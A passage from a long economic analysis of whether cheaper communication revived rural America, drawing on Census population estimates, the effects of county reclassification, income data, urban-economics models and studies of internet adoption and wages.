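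The newest estimates, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Slow Growth Impacts Nation’s Largest Counties Hardest* (2026), cover the year to July 2025. The rural column combines "micropolitan" areas, which are centered on towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people, with counties outside any metropolitan or micropolitan area.

| Year to July 2025 | Metropolitan | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Population at the end | 295.5 million | 46.3 million |
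| Change | +1,704,826 (0.6%) | +76,234 (0.2%) |
| Births minus deaths | +613,743 | −94,885 |
| Net migration within the US | −119,205 | +119,205 |
| Net migration from abroad | +1,209,432 | +52,810 |

The components differ from the totals by fewer than 1,000 people. Metropolitan areas did lose residents to the countryside, as the forecasters had hoped, but the net loss in a year was about one resident in 2,500. At that rate, losing 1 percent would take 25 years.

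Rural growth also fell by more than half, from 167,847 the year before. The Census Bureau's rates imply that net migration from abroad to rural counties dropped from about 129,000 to 53,000, accounting for more than 80 percent of the slowdown. Moves from American cities declined much less, from about 132,000 to 119,000. Recent ups and downs in rural growth therefore depend heavily on immigration, which none of the forecasters was writing about.

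The estimates are imprecise and can be revised substantially. An earlier set put rural growth in the year to July 2024 at 134,540, a fifth below the current figure for that year. Kolko's *With Less Immigration, Urban Growth Slowed in 2025* attributes unusually large revisions to a new way of allocating humanitarian migrants to places. The bureau now relies more on immigration court filings than on surveys, which missed many of these migrants. In some places, the new method raised or lowered the population estimate by as much as 1 percent.

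Comparing figures from before and after the revision can be misleading, and the Census Bureau warns against it. The Daily Yonder's *Rural America is gaining residents* (2026) compared the new figure for 2025 with the old one for 2024 and described growth as "slowing slightly."

### Which counties gained

The 50 counties with at least a million residents lost a net 637,634 people to the rest of the country in the year to July 2025. Counties of 50,000 to 999,999 people had a net gain equal to 84 percent of that loss, so the loss is weaker evidence than it first appears for the emptying of great cities that Gilder predicted. Counties with under 15,000 people gained 8,773 people through migration, just over 1 percent of the loss, and still shrank because their deaths exceeded their births by more than that.

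People who leave the biggest cities mostly go to suburbs and smaller cities. Kolko finds the same pattern when he separates dense urban counties from the suburbs around them. Urban counties grew more slowly than any other type in 2025, including rural areas, although metropolitan areas as a whole grew faster than rural ones. Kolko attributes the moves mainly to housing costs. Departures from urban counties had been rising since the early 2010s, surged in the pandemic, and by 2024 had returned to their earlier trend.

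Recreation has been the most reliable sign of growth in rural counties for decades. In the 1990s, Johnson and Beale classed 285 rural counties as recreational and found that 93 percent of them grew between 1990 and 1996. All 190 counties with a history of attracting retirees grew. Grand County, Utah, lost 20 percent of its people in the 1980s after its uranium mines shut, then promoted itself to mountain bikers and grew by 18.2 percent in six years.

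The pattern continued after 2020. In the January 2026 edition, Farrigan and colleagues report that recreation counties had higher net migration rates than metropolitan counties through 2024, though their rate had been falling since 2022. Farming counties had almost no net migration on average. Mining counties lost people to migration until 2022 and then gained a few.

Recreation cannot explain most of rural population growth, however. In the year to July 2025, recreation counties added about 11,000 people, roughly 15 percent of the total, according to a Daily Yonder breakdown by each county's main industry. Manufacturing counties added nearly 23,000, counties with no dominant industry 27,000, and farming counties 2,600, while mining counties lost 2,800. Recreation counties attract people at a high rate, but most rural Americans live elsewhere.

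Rural population growth also depends on distance from a city. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Nonmetropolitan populations grew in recreation counties* found fast growth from 2020 to 2024 in the Ozarks, the upper Great Lakes and the intermountain West, and in rural counties next to Nashville, Atlanta and Dallas-Fort Worth. In the year to July 2023, sparsely populated counties next to a metropolitan area had more than twice the net migration rate of equally sparse remote counties, the only group to lose population.

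About half of all rural counties are still shrinking. Melotte (2026), in *Half of All Rural Counties Are Losing Population*, counted 998 that declined between 2020 and 2025, with a combined loss of nearly 460,000 people. In about 64 percent of these, the main reason was natural decrease, meaning more deaths than births. This was the main cause in northern New Mexico and central Appalachia, while departures mattered more in rural Alaska, West Texas and the Dakotas. Cheaper communication might help places that young workers are leaving, but it would do little in the short run where most residents are already old.

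### How reclassification removes the growth

Most of the apparent loss of 7.5 million people from rural America since 1996 comes from counties being reclassified as metropolitan, while the residents or their children stayed where they were. The number of counties classified as rural fell from 2,304 in 1993 to 1,958 by 2023. Johnson and Lichter's Carsey School of Public Policy brief covers reclassification since 1970. The metropolitan share of the population rose from 67 percent in 1970 to 86 percent in 2019, and the whole rise came from the 753 reclassified counties. Counting only the 419 counties that were already metropolitan in 1970, the share would have slipped to 64 percent.

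In the made-up case of ten counties, two of which doubled in population and were reclassified as urban, the official rural total fell by 23 percent. Official growth rates usually avoid this error by following the same counties throughout. But if statisticians apply the latest boundaries to the past, they report the 3 percent fall in the eight counties that stayed rural and leave out the two that grew.

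Van Dam (2019), in *The real (surprisingly comforting) reason rural America is doomed to decline*, applied the original 1950 metropolitan classification and found that rural America had about as many people as urban America and was growing faster. He also cited a paper by Johnson, Lichter and John Cromartie that attributed the rural losses since 2010 entirely to changed definitions. The economists Stephan Goetz, Mark Partridge and Heather Stephens found in 2018 that, in the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton would have won only the counties in the 1950 metropolitan group, and Donald Trump would have won every group added later.

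Their result suggests that people in reclassified places still have something in common with rural voters. Similarly, in a 2017 poll that Van Dam cites, about six in ten adults who called themselves rural lived in metropolitan areas. Bracken County, Kentucky, where hay trucks and Amish buggies slow the traffic, was reclassified as part of the Cincinnati metropolitan area in 2003 because of its commuters.

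Commuter counties like Bracken offer little support for the forecasters' predictions, but Cheyenne and Casper offer more. Both were once officially rural, and between 2010 and 2017 they added more people than the rest of Wyoming combined. They became metropolitan by growing into small cities of their own, which is close to what Goldmark wanted for his 3,000 towns. Johnson and Lichter found that the 753 counties included both counties on the edge of an existing metropolitan area and counties that formed a new one.

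Some places now counted as rural may soon lose that classification. Jackson County, Georgia, near Atlanta, grew from 75,945 people in April 2020 to 99,265 in July 2025. The ten micropolitan areas that gained most in the last year added 26,389 people, equal to 35 percent of all net rural growth. If the government reclassifies them as metropolitan after the 2030 census, histories of rural America that use the new boundaries will omit their growth.

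Counties sometimes change from metropolitan to rural. Seaford, Delaware, which had the largest rural population gain in the year to July 2025, was metropolitan under the 2020 boundaries. The area has 277,140 people but now counts as rural because it has no urban core large enough to make it metropolitan. Its 5,907 new residents account for about 8 percent of rural growth that year, and would have counted as metropolitan growth under the earlier boundaries.

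### Incomes and jobs

Rural households had a median income of $60,459 in 2023, compared with $81,270 for metropolitan households. Since 2014, rural income had risen 14.3 percent after inflation and metropolitan income 16.8 percent. The gap widened from about $16,700 in 2014 to $20,600 by 2019 and has stayed near $20,800 since 2021. Rural income fell from 76 percent of metropolitan income in 2014 to 74 percent in 2023.

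Living costs are about 12 percent below the national average in rural areas, according to Farrigan and colleagues, so the rural median income buys what $68,531 would buy at average prices. That is $9,188 below the national median of $77,719. Cheaper housing and services close nearly half of the unadjusted income gap and help explain why a household might feel better off after moving to a rural county for less pay.

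Rural income and population did not grow fastest at the same time. Rural median income rose by an average of $1,324 a year between 2014 and 2019, late in a decade of population loss, but by only $527 a year from 2021 to 2023, when people were moving in. Farrigan and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to inflation.

Rural employment figures look better than those for relative income. Rural residents held about 20 million jobs in 2024, more than in 2019, although job growth was slower than in metropolitan areas throughout the decade. Health care and social assistance employed the most people, followed by manufacturing. Telework is not an obvious source of jobs in either sector, since nurses and factory workers have to be on site.

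Reclassification also affects income figures. In the made-up case, the two growing counties end up with 120,000 of the 352,000 people. Suppose households are the same size everywhere and earn an average of $60,000 in those two counties and $50,000 in the eight shrinking ones. The rural average falls from about $53,400 to $50,000 when the two counties become metropolitan, although nobody's pay has changed. The metropolitan average may also fall if the new counties are poorer than the old ones, but by less because metropolitan areas have many more people.

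The data on median incomes follow the official boundaries as they change, so reclassification could explain some of the widening of the income gap since 2014. Johnson and Lichter found that counties which became metropolitan early on were already better off than those that stayed rural. Their income per person was 16.6 percent higher in 1970 and 21 percent higher by 2017, so most of the difference existed before they were reclassified.

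### Upturns and new technologies

The table shows rural population change and the communications technology that was spreading in each period. The percentages are based on different sets of boundaries, so small differences between them mean little.

| Period | Rural population | Technology spreading | Other causes that researchers name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Up 14% | Hardly any in rural areas | Factories and services moving out, a taste for rural life |
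| 1980s | Up slightly | Personal computers, satellite links | Farm crisis, factory and mine closures |
| 1990–96 | Up 5.9% | Fax machines, e-mail, the early web | Factories, retirement, recreation, highways, prisons |
| 2000s | Up | Home broadband, mobile phones | A housing bubble from 2003 to 2006 |
| 2010s | Down | Smartphones, faster broadband | Aging, low birth rates, young adults leaving |
| 2020–25 | Up about 1% | Video calls and telework | Recreation, housing costs, immigration |

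The largest increase in rural population came when rural areas had almost none of the new technology, and the only fall came when they had more of it than ever. If anything, this is the opposite of what the forecasters predicted. It is weak evidence against them, though, because the best-performing counties dropped out of the rural group after every census, so later decades would look worse than earlier ones even if nothing else had changed. Lichter told Van Dam that the rural areas left after 2010 were "pretty disadvantaged" for this reason. There are also only six periods to compare, and many other things changed in each.

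Several of those changes could have produced an upturn without any new network. The large baby boom generation, for instance, has been turning 65 since 2011. People move to mining and oil areas when prices are high and leave when prices fall. Chaffee County, Colorado, lost its molybdenum mine in the 1980s and then grew 15.7 percent from 1990 to 1996, partly because people were escaping congestion around Denver and workers could no longer afford to live in the nearby ski resorts. From 2003 to 2006, urban counties lagged all others for the only time this century before the pandemic. Kolko attributes this to the housing bubble, when builders put up homes on the outskirts and buyers followed. Home broadband was spreading fast in the same years, so people who believed the forecasts could have credited broadband instead.

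The upturn since 2020 is the one most plausibly caused by technology, because telework and rural migration jumped together. But if distance had stopped mattering, as the boldest forecasts claimed, remote counties should have gained the most, since distance had held them back the most, and instead they did worst. Growth near big cities is consistent with a more modest prediction, that people who go to the office twice a week will accept a longer drive, but it is equally consistent with people moving for cheap housing.

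The Census Bureau's population estimates don't show whether a newcomer works for a distant employer, has retired or took a job at the local hospital, because the Bureau builds them from records of births, deaths and moves. Net figures also don't show who is moving. A county that loses 500 people in their twenties and gains 600 in their sixties records a net gain of 100, the same as a county where 100 programmers arrived and nobody left, though the two counties' schools and future births would be very different.

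The figures also lack the most important comparison, which is with what would have happened without the technology. Rural counties lost people in the 2010s with broadband. Without it, they might have lost more, or equally they might have lost fewer, if online shopping and distant employers drew money and young workers away.

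## Economic models of distance and cities

Economists have tried to supply the missing comparison with models of where firms and workers choose to locate, in which they make communication cheaper and see who moves. The agglomeration explanation of the failed forecasts draws on these models, but they support it less firmly than its defenders often suggest. In some of them, cheaper communication can revive rural regions, as the forecasters predicted.

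### Why people produce more near one another

Economists usually trace agglomeration economies to sharing, matching and learning. Firms in a city share suppliers and facilities that no single firm could support. If a patent lawyer needs 50 client firms to make a living, a city with 1,000 such firms can support 20 lawyers, while a town with five cannot support one. Airports, testing laboratories and machine repair shops also need a minimum number of customers.

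Matching is the pairing of workers with jobs. An accountant who specializes in shipping might find one suitable employer in a small town and thirty in a port city. In the city, the accountant is more likely to find a job that uses the specialty and can change employers without moving house. Employers there also have more candidates for each post.

People also learn from those around them. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that where an industry clusters, its secrets stop being secret and are, "as it were, in the air." Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023), in *Location, Location, Location*, found some evidence for this in the quarterly earnings of American workers from 2010 to 2018. Among young workers then employed outside the largest labor markets, each earlier year of work had raised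 pay by about 3.3 percent if spent in one of those markets and by about 1.6 percent if spent elsewhere. Workers keep the gain when they leave, so a city can train people who later move to smaller places.

Communications technology probably weakens some of these advantages more than others. A small-town firm can now consult the patent lawyer by video, and telework gives the accountant more employers to choose from, but overhearing a useful conversation is harder through a screen. Estimates of what cities add to productivity usually combine all three advantages, so a forecaster cannot tell from them how much a network could replace.

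### How much density is worth

Economists commonly write the relationship as a power:

productivity = A × density^ε

A stands for everything else that makes a place productive, such as machinery, schooling or a harbor. The power ε, called an elasticity, is roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when density rises by 1 percent. An often-used value is 0.04, from the review *The economic effects of density* (Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani, 2019). At that value, a place 100 times denser than another is about 20 percent more productive, because 100^0.04 is about 1.20. Doubling density raises productivity by less than 3 percent.

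Donovan, Graaff and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling urban advantages*, pooled 6,684 estimates from 294 studies in 54 countries and concluded that the power probably lies between 0.015 and 0.039. At those values, a place 100 times denser is between 7 and 20 percent more productive. They found that studies with larger estimates were more likely to get published, which had pushed earlier averages up. They also found that the power for manufacturing had fallen in recent decades, possibly because freight became cheaper and environmental rules stricter, so factories seem to need cities less than they used to.

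Simple comparisons of city and country pay greatly overstate what a worker gains from being in a city, partly because able people tend to live in high-paying places. Card and his coauthors separated the effects of workers and places by comparing what the same person earned at different employers. They studied commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people travel to work and which cover the whole country, including rural areas. Differences between workers accounted for about half of the variation in average pay between zones, and the places themselves accounted for the rest.

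College graduates earn about 60 percent more in a zone with 100 times as many people, but the place itself raises their pay by only about 22 percent. Workers without a college education earn just under 20 percent more, of which the place accounts for about 10 percentage points. Someone who leaves a big city for a small town therefore stands to lose much less pay than the raw gap suggests, and people without degrees stand to lose the least.

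Attracting a well-paid industry would not close much of the pay gap with big cities either. Card and colleagues found that the mix of industries explained only about 2.5 percent of the differences in how much places add to workers' pay. Big cities pay more in nearly every industry.

A firm should leave a city if it would save more on rent and wages than it would lose in output. Suppose an employee in a city produces $120,000 a year. If productivity rises with density to the power of 0.04, the same employee would produce about $100,000 in a town with a hundredth of the density, so the firm should move only if it would save more than $20,000 per employee. If wages and office space cost $80,000 and $10,000 in the city but $66,000 and $3,000 in the town, the firm would save $21,000 and should move, though only by a narrow margin. If the town's wage is $70,000, the firm would save only $17,000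 and should stay. At a power of 0.015, the bottom of the range, it would lose only about $8,000 of output and should move in either case. A small change in an uncertain estimate can therefore reverse the decision, which is one reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

Workers also have to pay for housing. Card and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of housing costs with respect to commuting-zone size is at least 0.2, which makes housing at least two and a half times as expensive in a zone 100 times larger. If housing takes a third of a household's budget, pay would need an elasticity of about 0.07 to offset the higher housing costs. The effect of place on pay is well below that, even for graduates. In the journal version, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2025) conclude that workers who move to higher-wage areas can afford the same amount or less.

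This fits poorly with the simplest version of the agglomeration explanation, in which people stay in cities because leaving would make them poorer. Many would be no poorer, and some would be better off. They may stay because they like cities, have family there, expect their pay to grow faster or cannot find a suitable job elsewhere. Forecasters who thought that only a lack of technology kept city workers from moving to the cheaper countryside overlooked these reasons.

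### Calls that lead to meetings

Gaspar and Glaeser treated the question of whether electronic and in-person contact are substitutes or complements as a question of how many contacts people make. The lecture slides in Ponzetto (2012), *Agglomeration Economies in Transition*, set out their model. Each person has a project and can either pursue it alone or drop it to work with a partner. Nobody knows how good a partnership will be until it begins. The partners then decide whether to work together electronically or in person, and for how long. An hour in person achieves more than an hour on the telephone, but in-person contact also has a fixed cost, such as travel. Partners therefore meet in person in the best partnerships, use electronic contact in middling ones, and may abandon the worst.

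Suppose a partnership of quality q is worth q² by telephone and 2q² − 4 in person, where 4 is the cost of the trip. Partners meet if q is above 2 and telephone if it is below. If better technology raises the value of remote contact to 1.5q², the threshold rises to about 2.8. Partners with a q of 3 still make the trip, but those with a q of 2.5 switch from meeting to the screen, which is the substitution that the forecasters expected.

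The same improvement makes every electronic partnership worth 50 percent more, so some people who would have worked alone now look for a partner. Some of the partnerships they form will be good enough to justify meetings. Whether people meet more or less overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose someone has 100 contacts and sees 60 of them in person. When the technology improves, they move 15 of the 60 to the screen, but also make 60 new contacts and meet 27 of them. They now see 72 of 160 contacts in person, so the share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent but the number has risen by a fifth. If they had made only 20 new contacts and met the same 45 percent of them, they would see 54 people in person, fewer than before. At that share, total contacts must exceed about 133 for the number seen in person to rise. The forecasters considered the contacts that moved to the screen but left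 out the new ones that led to meetings.

In the model, trips cost less in the city than in the countryside. If a trip costs 1 instead of 4, the break-even quality in the simple case falls from 2 to 1, so city residents meet more of their partners. They also form more partnerships, but their commutes get longer as the city grows. Better telecommunications make life more productive in both places, so the city grows only if its residents spend more time communicating electronically than people in the countryside do. Kolko's finding for the Boston Fed that e-mail was most common in the largest cities fits this condition, although he counted users, not hours.

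In this model, cheaper travel has a clearer effect than cheaper calls. The city always shrinks when trips cost less for people who live outside it. This may be why highways keep appearing among the causes of rural growth in the 1990s, although highways also let people commute.

Most of the evidence Ponzetto lists from Gaspar and Glaeser is about telephones. Most calls are between people who are near each other. Telephone use was higher in cities in both Japan and the United States, and countries with more telephones were more urban even after allowing for national income. American cities did not grow more slowly after the telephone appeared. Business travel had grown faster than the economy since 1970, and economists had coauthored more papers since 1960, including with people at the same university or in the same city. The evidence on internet use was inconclusive.

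This evidence does not rule out other causes. Airline deregulation in the late 1970s made flights cheaper, which would also have increased business travel. People call their neighbors because they already know them, and would do so whether or not the telephone encouraged more meetings. The evidence is still good enough to reject the idea that the telephone emptied cities, and Gaspar and Glaeser claimed little more than that.

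*The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007) contains contrary evidence that cities became more similar in size, and economic activity more spread out, as telephone lines per person increased. The evidence on internet use pointed the same way but was more speculative. This can be true alongside the earlier findings, because activity might spread from the largest cities to mid-sized ones, as Kolko's e-mail industries did, while the total amount of city life stays the same or grows. Neither outcome would help a farming county, since the activity would remain in cities.

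### Why New York recovered and Detroit did not

Of the 20 American cities that had more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle had shrunk by 1980. Some then recovered. In 1977, the average worker in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, earned slightly more than the average worker in Manhattan, but by 2002 earned less than 60 percent as much. Glaeser and Ponzetto built a model in which cheaper communication causes both the decline and the recovery.

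One economic model has a single city and a hinterland that covers everywhere else. Workers can farm, make advanced goods or invent new ones. Land is scarce in the city and free outside it. Inventors are more productive near other inventors, and some people are much better at inventing than others. Farming stays outside the city because it needs the most land and gains the least from being there, while inventors stay in the city because they need the least land and gain the most. Manufacturers fall in between, and some locate in each place.

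When communication becomes cheaper, a head office in the city can run a distant factory more easily, so manufacturing moves out. Urban land prices fall, and so does the pay of the production workers who remain. This happened to Detroit, and to New York in the 1970s. But inventors benefit, because city space costs them less. Advanced goods also become cheaper to produce, so people may buy more of them and inventors earn more from a new idea. More people therefore become inventors, and they gather in the city.

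The city's population grows because inventing takes up less land than manufacturing. Suppose the city has 1,000 plots. A factory worker uses four of them, counting a home and a share of the factory floor, and an inventor uses two. With 100 factory workers and 300 inventors, the city is full at 400 people. When 50 factory workers leave, they free 200 plots, enough for 100 inventors, and the population rises to 450. In lower Manhattan, for example, warehouses became loft apartments.

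The model's total population is fixed, so if the city gains people, the hinterland must lose them, even as its factory output rises. Cheap communication lets companies leave the city, as the forecasters predicted, but the countryside still shrinks. The model's hinterland also stands for any cheaper place, and Ponzetto's slides mention China alongside it. A factory that leaves Detroit may go to rural Tennessee for a decade and then overseas.

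In a version of the model with two cities, all the inventors cluster in one. As communication improves, that city gains people and income relative to the other, which makes only goods. If manufacturing leaves the inventors' city altogether, further improvements cannot increase its population, because the land is full, but they can raise land prices. Glaeser and Ponzetto suggest that this describes New York and Boston after 1980.

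They describe their evidence as suggestive. Since nobody records how inventive a city is, they used the share of its workers in the most educated private-sector occupations, such as engineering and law. Across 85 metropolitan areas, a share 1 percentage point higher in 1980 was associated with income growth about 5 percent higher by 2000. The link weakened but remained after they allowed for the share of residents with degrees. Cities with a higher share of these workers did not gain population faster, except in the Northeast and Midwest, and there the link disappeared after the same adjustment.

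These results fit the model, but they would also fit any other explanation for the growing value of educated workers after 1980, such as computers that made them more productive wherever they worked. Glaeser and Ponzetto did not measure communication costs in any city. Their comparison also leaves out rural areas, so it can't test the model's implications for them.

The result also depends on inventors continuing to need to work near one another. Suppose that in this model a distant colleague is half as useful as a nearby one, and an inventor's output is proportional to the number of useful colleagues raised to the power 0.2. An inventor who leaves the city loses about 13 percent of output, since 0.5^0.2 is about 0.87. If video calls make a distant colleague 90 percent as useful, the loss falls to about 2 percent, which cheap land may easily offset. Glaeser and Ponzetto acknowledged that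 innovation might also leave cities, calling this "the great challenge to urban areas", but thought it unlikely because inventive people had so far kept settling near one another.

Even then, the forecasters might have been wrong about who would go. In the model, people who leave lose a percentage of their output, which costs the most inventive people the most money, while everyone saves the same amount on land. The less talented inventors therefore leave first. Gilder instead expected the best and brightest to lead the retreat to the country.

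### Costs that concentrate activity and then disperse it

Another group of models concerns the cost of moving goods. In *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, Krugman (1990) modelled how two identical regions could become an industrial core and a farming periphery. Manufacturers want to be near their customers, many of whom are factory workers, so they also want to be near other factories. When transport costs are high, firms spread out to serve each region locally. If costs fall below a critical level, a region that gets slightly ahead attracts more firms, whose workers add to its demand, until all manufacturing is there.

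In the slides for his 2008 Nobel lecture, Krugman started from the idea that a firm with a plant in the larger region should build a second one in the smaller region only if the plant costs less than shipping goods there.

A made-up example extends this to show why the effect of falling costs can reverse. Farmers, who cannot move, buy 800,000 units of a product a year, 400,000 in each of two regions. Factory workers, who all live in one region, buy another 200,000, so that region buys 600,000 and the other 400,000. The firm that makes the product pays $11 million a year to run each plant, regardless of output. Lower wages in the smaller region save $2.50 on each unit made there. The table gives the firm's annual cost in millions of dollars, leaving out costs that are the same everywhere.

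| Shipping cost per unit | A plant in each region | One plant in the larger region | One plant in the smaller region | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 26.5 | Both regions |
| $20 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 20.5 | Larger region |
| $5 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 11.5 | Smaller region |

When shipping is expensive, the smaller region keeps a plant because distance protects the plant from competition. Cheaper shipping removes that protection and the plant closes, much as Wal-Mart's purchasing network removed the protection distance gave small-town shops. When shipping is very cheap, being near customers hardly matters, and the firm goes where labor is cheapest. A forecaster who looked at only one of these changes would expect either continued rural decline or a revival, depending on which one.

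In Puga's (1996) model, from *The rise and fall of regional inequalities*, whether industry eventually spreads to regions without it depends on whether workers move. His trade costs include the difficulty of exchanging information and supporting customers at a distance, so better communication lowers them too. As trade costs fall, industry first concentrates. If workers cannot or will not move between regions, wages stay lower in the region without industry, and firms move there once trade costs are low enough. If workers do move, they follow the firms, the difference in living standards closes, and industry stays concentrated.

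Puga wrote about Europe, where people rarely moved between regions, and contrasted it with the United States, where they moved much more. By his reasoning, when young Americans leave the countryside for city jobs, rural areas lose the cheap labor that would have attracted firms. Cheaper communication would therefore be less likely to revive rural regions in the United States than in many other countries.

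Other economists have reached different conclusions by changing the assumptions. If housing is scarce in the core, or people differ in where they like to live, activity can spread out again at low trade costs even when workers are free to move. Tabuchi, Thisse and Zhu (2016), in *Does Technological Progress Magnify Regional Disparities?*, find that rising productivity in manufacturing concentrates activity while falling transport costs disperse it. A new technology often does both, so the overall result depends on which effect is stronger.

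In these models, cheaper communication can favor either cities or rural regions, depending on how useful distant colleagues are, how many new contacts people want, how readily workers move, and how far costs have already fallen. The models therefore do not prove that the forecasts had to fail. The forecasters assumed one set of conditions, and people who now cite the models against them sometimes assume another. The later rise and fall also lets believers in rural revival explain any failure by saying that costs have not yet fallen far enough. That claim, like the claim that rural access was never good enough, can be tested only if someone specifies the critical level in advance.

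### What the models leave out

Krugman (1998) listed market size, large labor markets and the spread of knowledge as forces that concentrate economic activity, and immobile resources, land rents and congestion as forces that disperse it. He and his colleagues had mostly modeled only market size and immobile resources, which he said they chose more because they were convenient to model than because of the evidence. By 2011 he thought the models fitted China better than rich countries, where information matters more than freight (Krugman 2011, *The New Economic Geography, Now Middle-aged*). The geographer Michael Storper disagreed, arguing in *From retro to avant-garde* (2011) that economists could update the models to cover cities that grow through innovation.

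Housing is probably the most important omission. Glaeser and Ponzetto give their city a fixed amount of land but do not model the planning rules and local opposition that affect how much can be built on it. If a successful city adds few homes, more demand raises rents instead of population, and some residents leave because they can no longer afford to stay. People then spread out even though the city's economic advantages have not weakened. These departures, which Kolko thinks explain most of the recent moves, look like the predicted dispersal but are caused by high rents.

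Amenities can draw people to cities or to the countryside. If workers give up purchasing power to live in big cities, they presumably get something else in return, such as restaurants, company or a choice of schools. Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani also found that density seemed to make life better on balance in a typical city in a rich country, though poorer residents might lose where housing is hard to build. But scenery is also an amenity, and cheaper communication would let more people who like lakes and mountains live near them. That would make recreation counties grow without changing the prospects of most other rural places.

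The models also almost entirely leave out schools, clinics and other public services, which have fixed costs like Krugman's factories. A clinic with a $2 million annual budget costs each resident $200 in a county of 10,000 people and $400 in a county of 5,000. As a county shrinks, its residents must each pay more or lose the clinic, and either may drive more people away. A few hundred teleworkers could help keep the clinic open, so in a place close to losing its services, a small migration might have a larger effect than the models imply.

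Finally, most of these models have only two kinds of place. The hinterland includes suburbs, small cities, ski resorts and remote farming counties, so a move from Manhattan to Nashville could count as dispersal. The models also assume that people live near their jobs, so none of them really covers someone who keeps a New York salary while living in Montana, the kind of person many forecasters had in mind.

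### Signs that dispersal has begun

A growing rural population is weak evidence that distance matters less, because expensive city housing can also cause it. Wages and rents help distinguish the two causes. If being near other people has become less valuable, the extra pay that workers earn in big cities should shrink, and city rents should fall relative to rents elsewhere. If people are leaving because cities have too few homes, both should stay high.

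| What to measure | If nearness matters less | If city housing is too scarce |
|---|---|---|
| What a big city adds to the same worker's pay | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Big-city rents relative to small-town rents | Fall | Stay high |
| Who leaves | People in skilled office jobs, who keep similar work | Mostly people who cannot afford the rent |
| Where office employers open new jobs | Increasingly outside big cities | Still mainly in big cities |

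The measurements should cover office and research work, because city rents also fall when factories leave, and Glaeser and Ponzetto's model already accounts for that. They should also separate places within commuting distance of a city from remote ones and keep county boundaries fixed. A rural revival would require skilled jobs and pay to rise in remote counties as well as in the suburbs.

Gaspar and Glaeser's model also predicts that if electronic contact has become a strong substitute for meeting in person, people will hold fewer meetings and take fewer business trips as they make more calls, and those who live far from cities will spend at least as much time on calls as city residents do. Card and his coauthors' data end in 2018, before the pandemic made video calls routine. Repeating their estimates for the years since 2020, separately for jobs that people can do from home, would show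 whether the 22 percent that a much larger labor market added to a graduate's pay has started to shrink.

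## Studies of places that gained internet access

In the models, cheaper communication can favor either cities or the countryside, so economists have also compared places that got the internet with places that did not. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different outcomes. A new network can bring in workers without raising pay, or raise firms' sales without creating jobs, and higher sales alone do not revive a region.

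### Business use of the internet, 1995 to 2000

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) examined whether business investment in the internet helped poorer American counties catch up with richer ones in the years when Gilder's and Cairncross's forecasts were new. The investment was associated with large wage gains in only 6 percent of counties, which were already rich, well educated and populous. Elsewhere, advanced internet use and wage growth seemed unrelated.

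The details come from a longer working paper, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009). A market research company, Harte Hanks, had interviewed businesses about their computers to sell the answers to technology firms. The economists used its records on 86,879 private workplaces with more than 100 employees. Most large workplaces had e-mail and web browsing by the end of the decade, so the economists looked at more demanding uses. A workplace counted as using "advanced internet" if it had committed to at least two of seven business uses, such as online purchasing, customer service or software that links a company's internal operations. They estimated the share of such workplaces in each of 2,743 counties.

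In simplified form, their main equation was:

wage growth = β × internet + φ × internet × leading + effects of other county traits

Here "internet" is the share of a county's large workplaces with advanced internet. "Leading" is 1 for counties that had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in computer-heavy industries, and 0 for others. β measures the link between internet use and wage growth in ordinary counties, and φ measures the extra link in leading ones. φ was large and positive, but it would have been negative if the internet had helped ordinary counties catch up.

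| 1995 to 2000 | 163 leading counties | 2,580 other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage growth | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| Part of it associated with advanced internet | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Extra job growth associated with advanced internet | 2.7 points | None measurable |

The leading counties might have boomed anyway and bought the technology with the proceeds. To test this, the economists repeated the analysis for each year from 1990 and found no link between later internet use and wages until 1996, when businesses began to invest heavily. They also used instrumental variables, including the number of programmers that a county's companies employed in other counties. Those programmers made it easier to set up the internet locally but had no obvious effect on local wages. The results were similar but less precise.

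These checks make it unlikely that the leading counties were simply continuing an older trend. They do less to rule out a boom that began around 1996 for other reasons and favored places with many firms that used computers. Excluding San Francisco or Santa Clara, the center of Silicon Valley, did not change the result. By 2005 the leading counties had kept their gains but had not pulled further ahead.

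The link did not hold in every leading county. Employers in the counties around Kalamazoo, Michigan, and Huntsville, Alabama, used a lot of advanced internet, yet wages in both places grew less than average. Nearly all the rural counties in the sample are in the other group of 2,580, because few counties with more than 150,000 people are rural. That group also contains many cities, so the split was between a small set of prosperous urban counties and everywhere else.

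Lack of access cannot explain why employers outside the leading counties who did invest in internet technology had so little effect on local wages. In earlier work, the same economists had found that businesses in thinly populated areas were especially likely to take up basic internet tools, which fits the forecasters' idea that remote firms had the most to gain from them. But using these basic tools had no measurable link with wage growth anywhere, perhaps because almost all businesses used them.

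The data leave out workplaces with 100 or fewer employees, where many rural people work, and 372 counties with no surveyed firms, most of them among the least populated. The wage figures are also not adjusted for local prices, so higher rents may have offset part of the gain in the leading counties. *The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, published in Communications of the ACM, lists skills, existing infrastructure and dense labor markets as possible reasons for the pattern, but its data could not separate them. It suggests that wider gains might appear over 20 to 30 years.

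### Patents and distant partners

Their next study, *Information Technology and the Distribution of Inventive Activity* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2014), is more favorable to the forecasts, although it found that invention became more concentrated. It used the same internet data but counted patents by the inventors' home counties, comparing 1990–1995 with 2000–2005. Patenting grew by 27 percent overall and by 50 percent in the quarter of counties that had patented most, but did not grow in the bottom half.

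The internet seems to have slowed this trend. Among counties that led in adopting advanced internet, the concentration of patenting hardly changed, because patenting grew faster in those that had started with little of it than in similar counties that adopted less. Most of the difference came from patents whose inventors lived in counties more than 50 miles apart. Inventors outside the main centers apparently found it easier to join distant teams, as the forecasters had expected.

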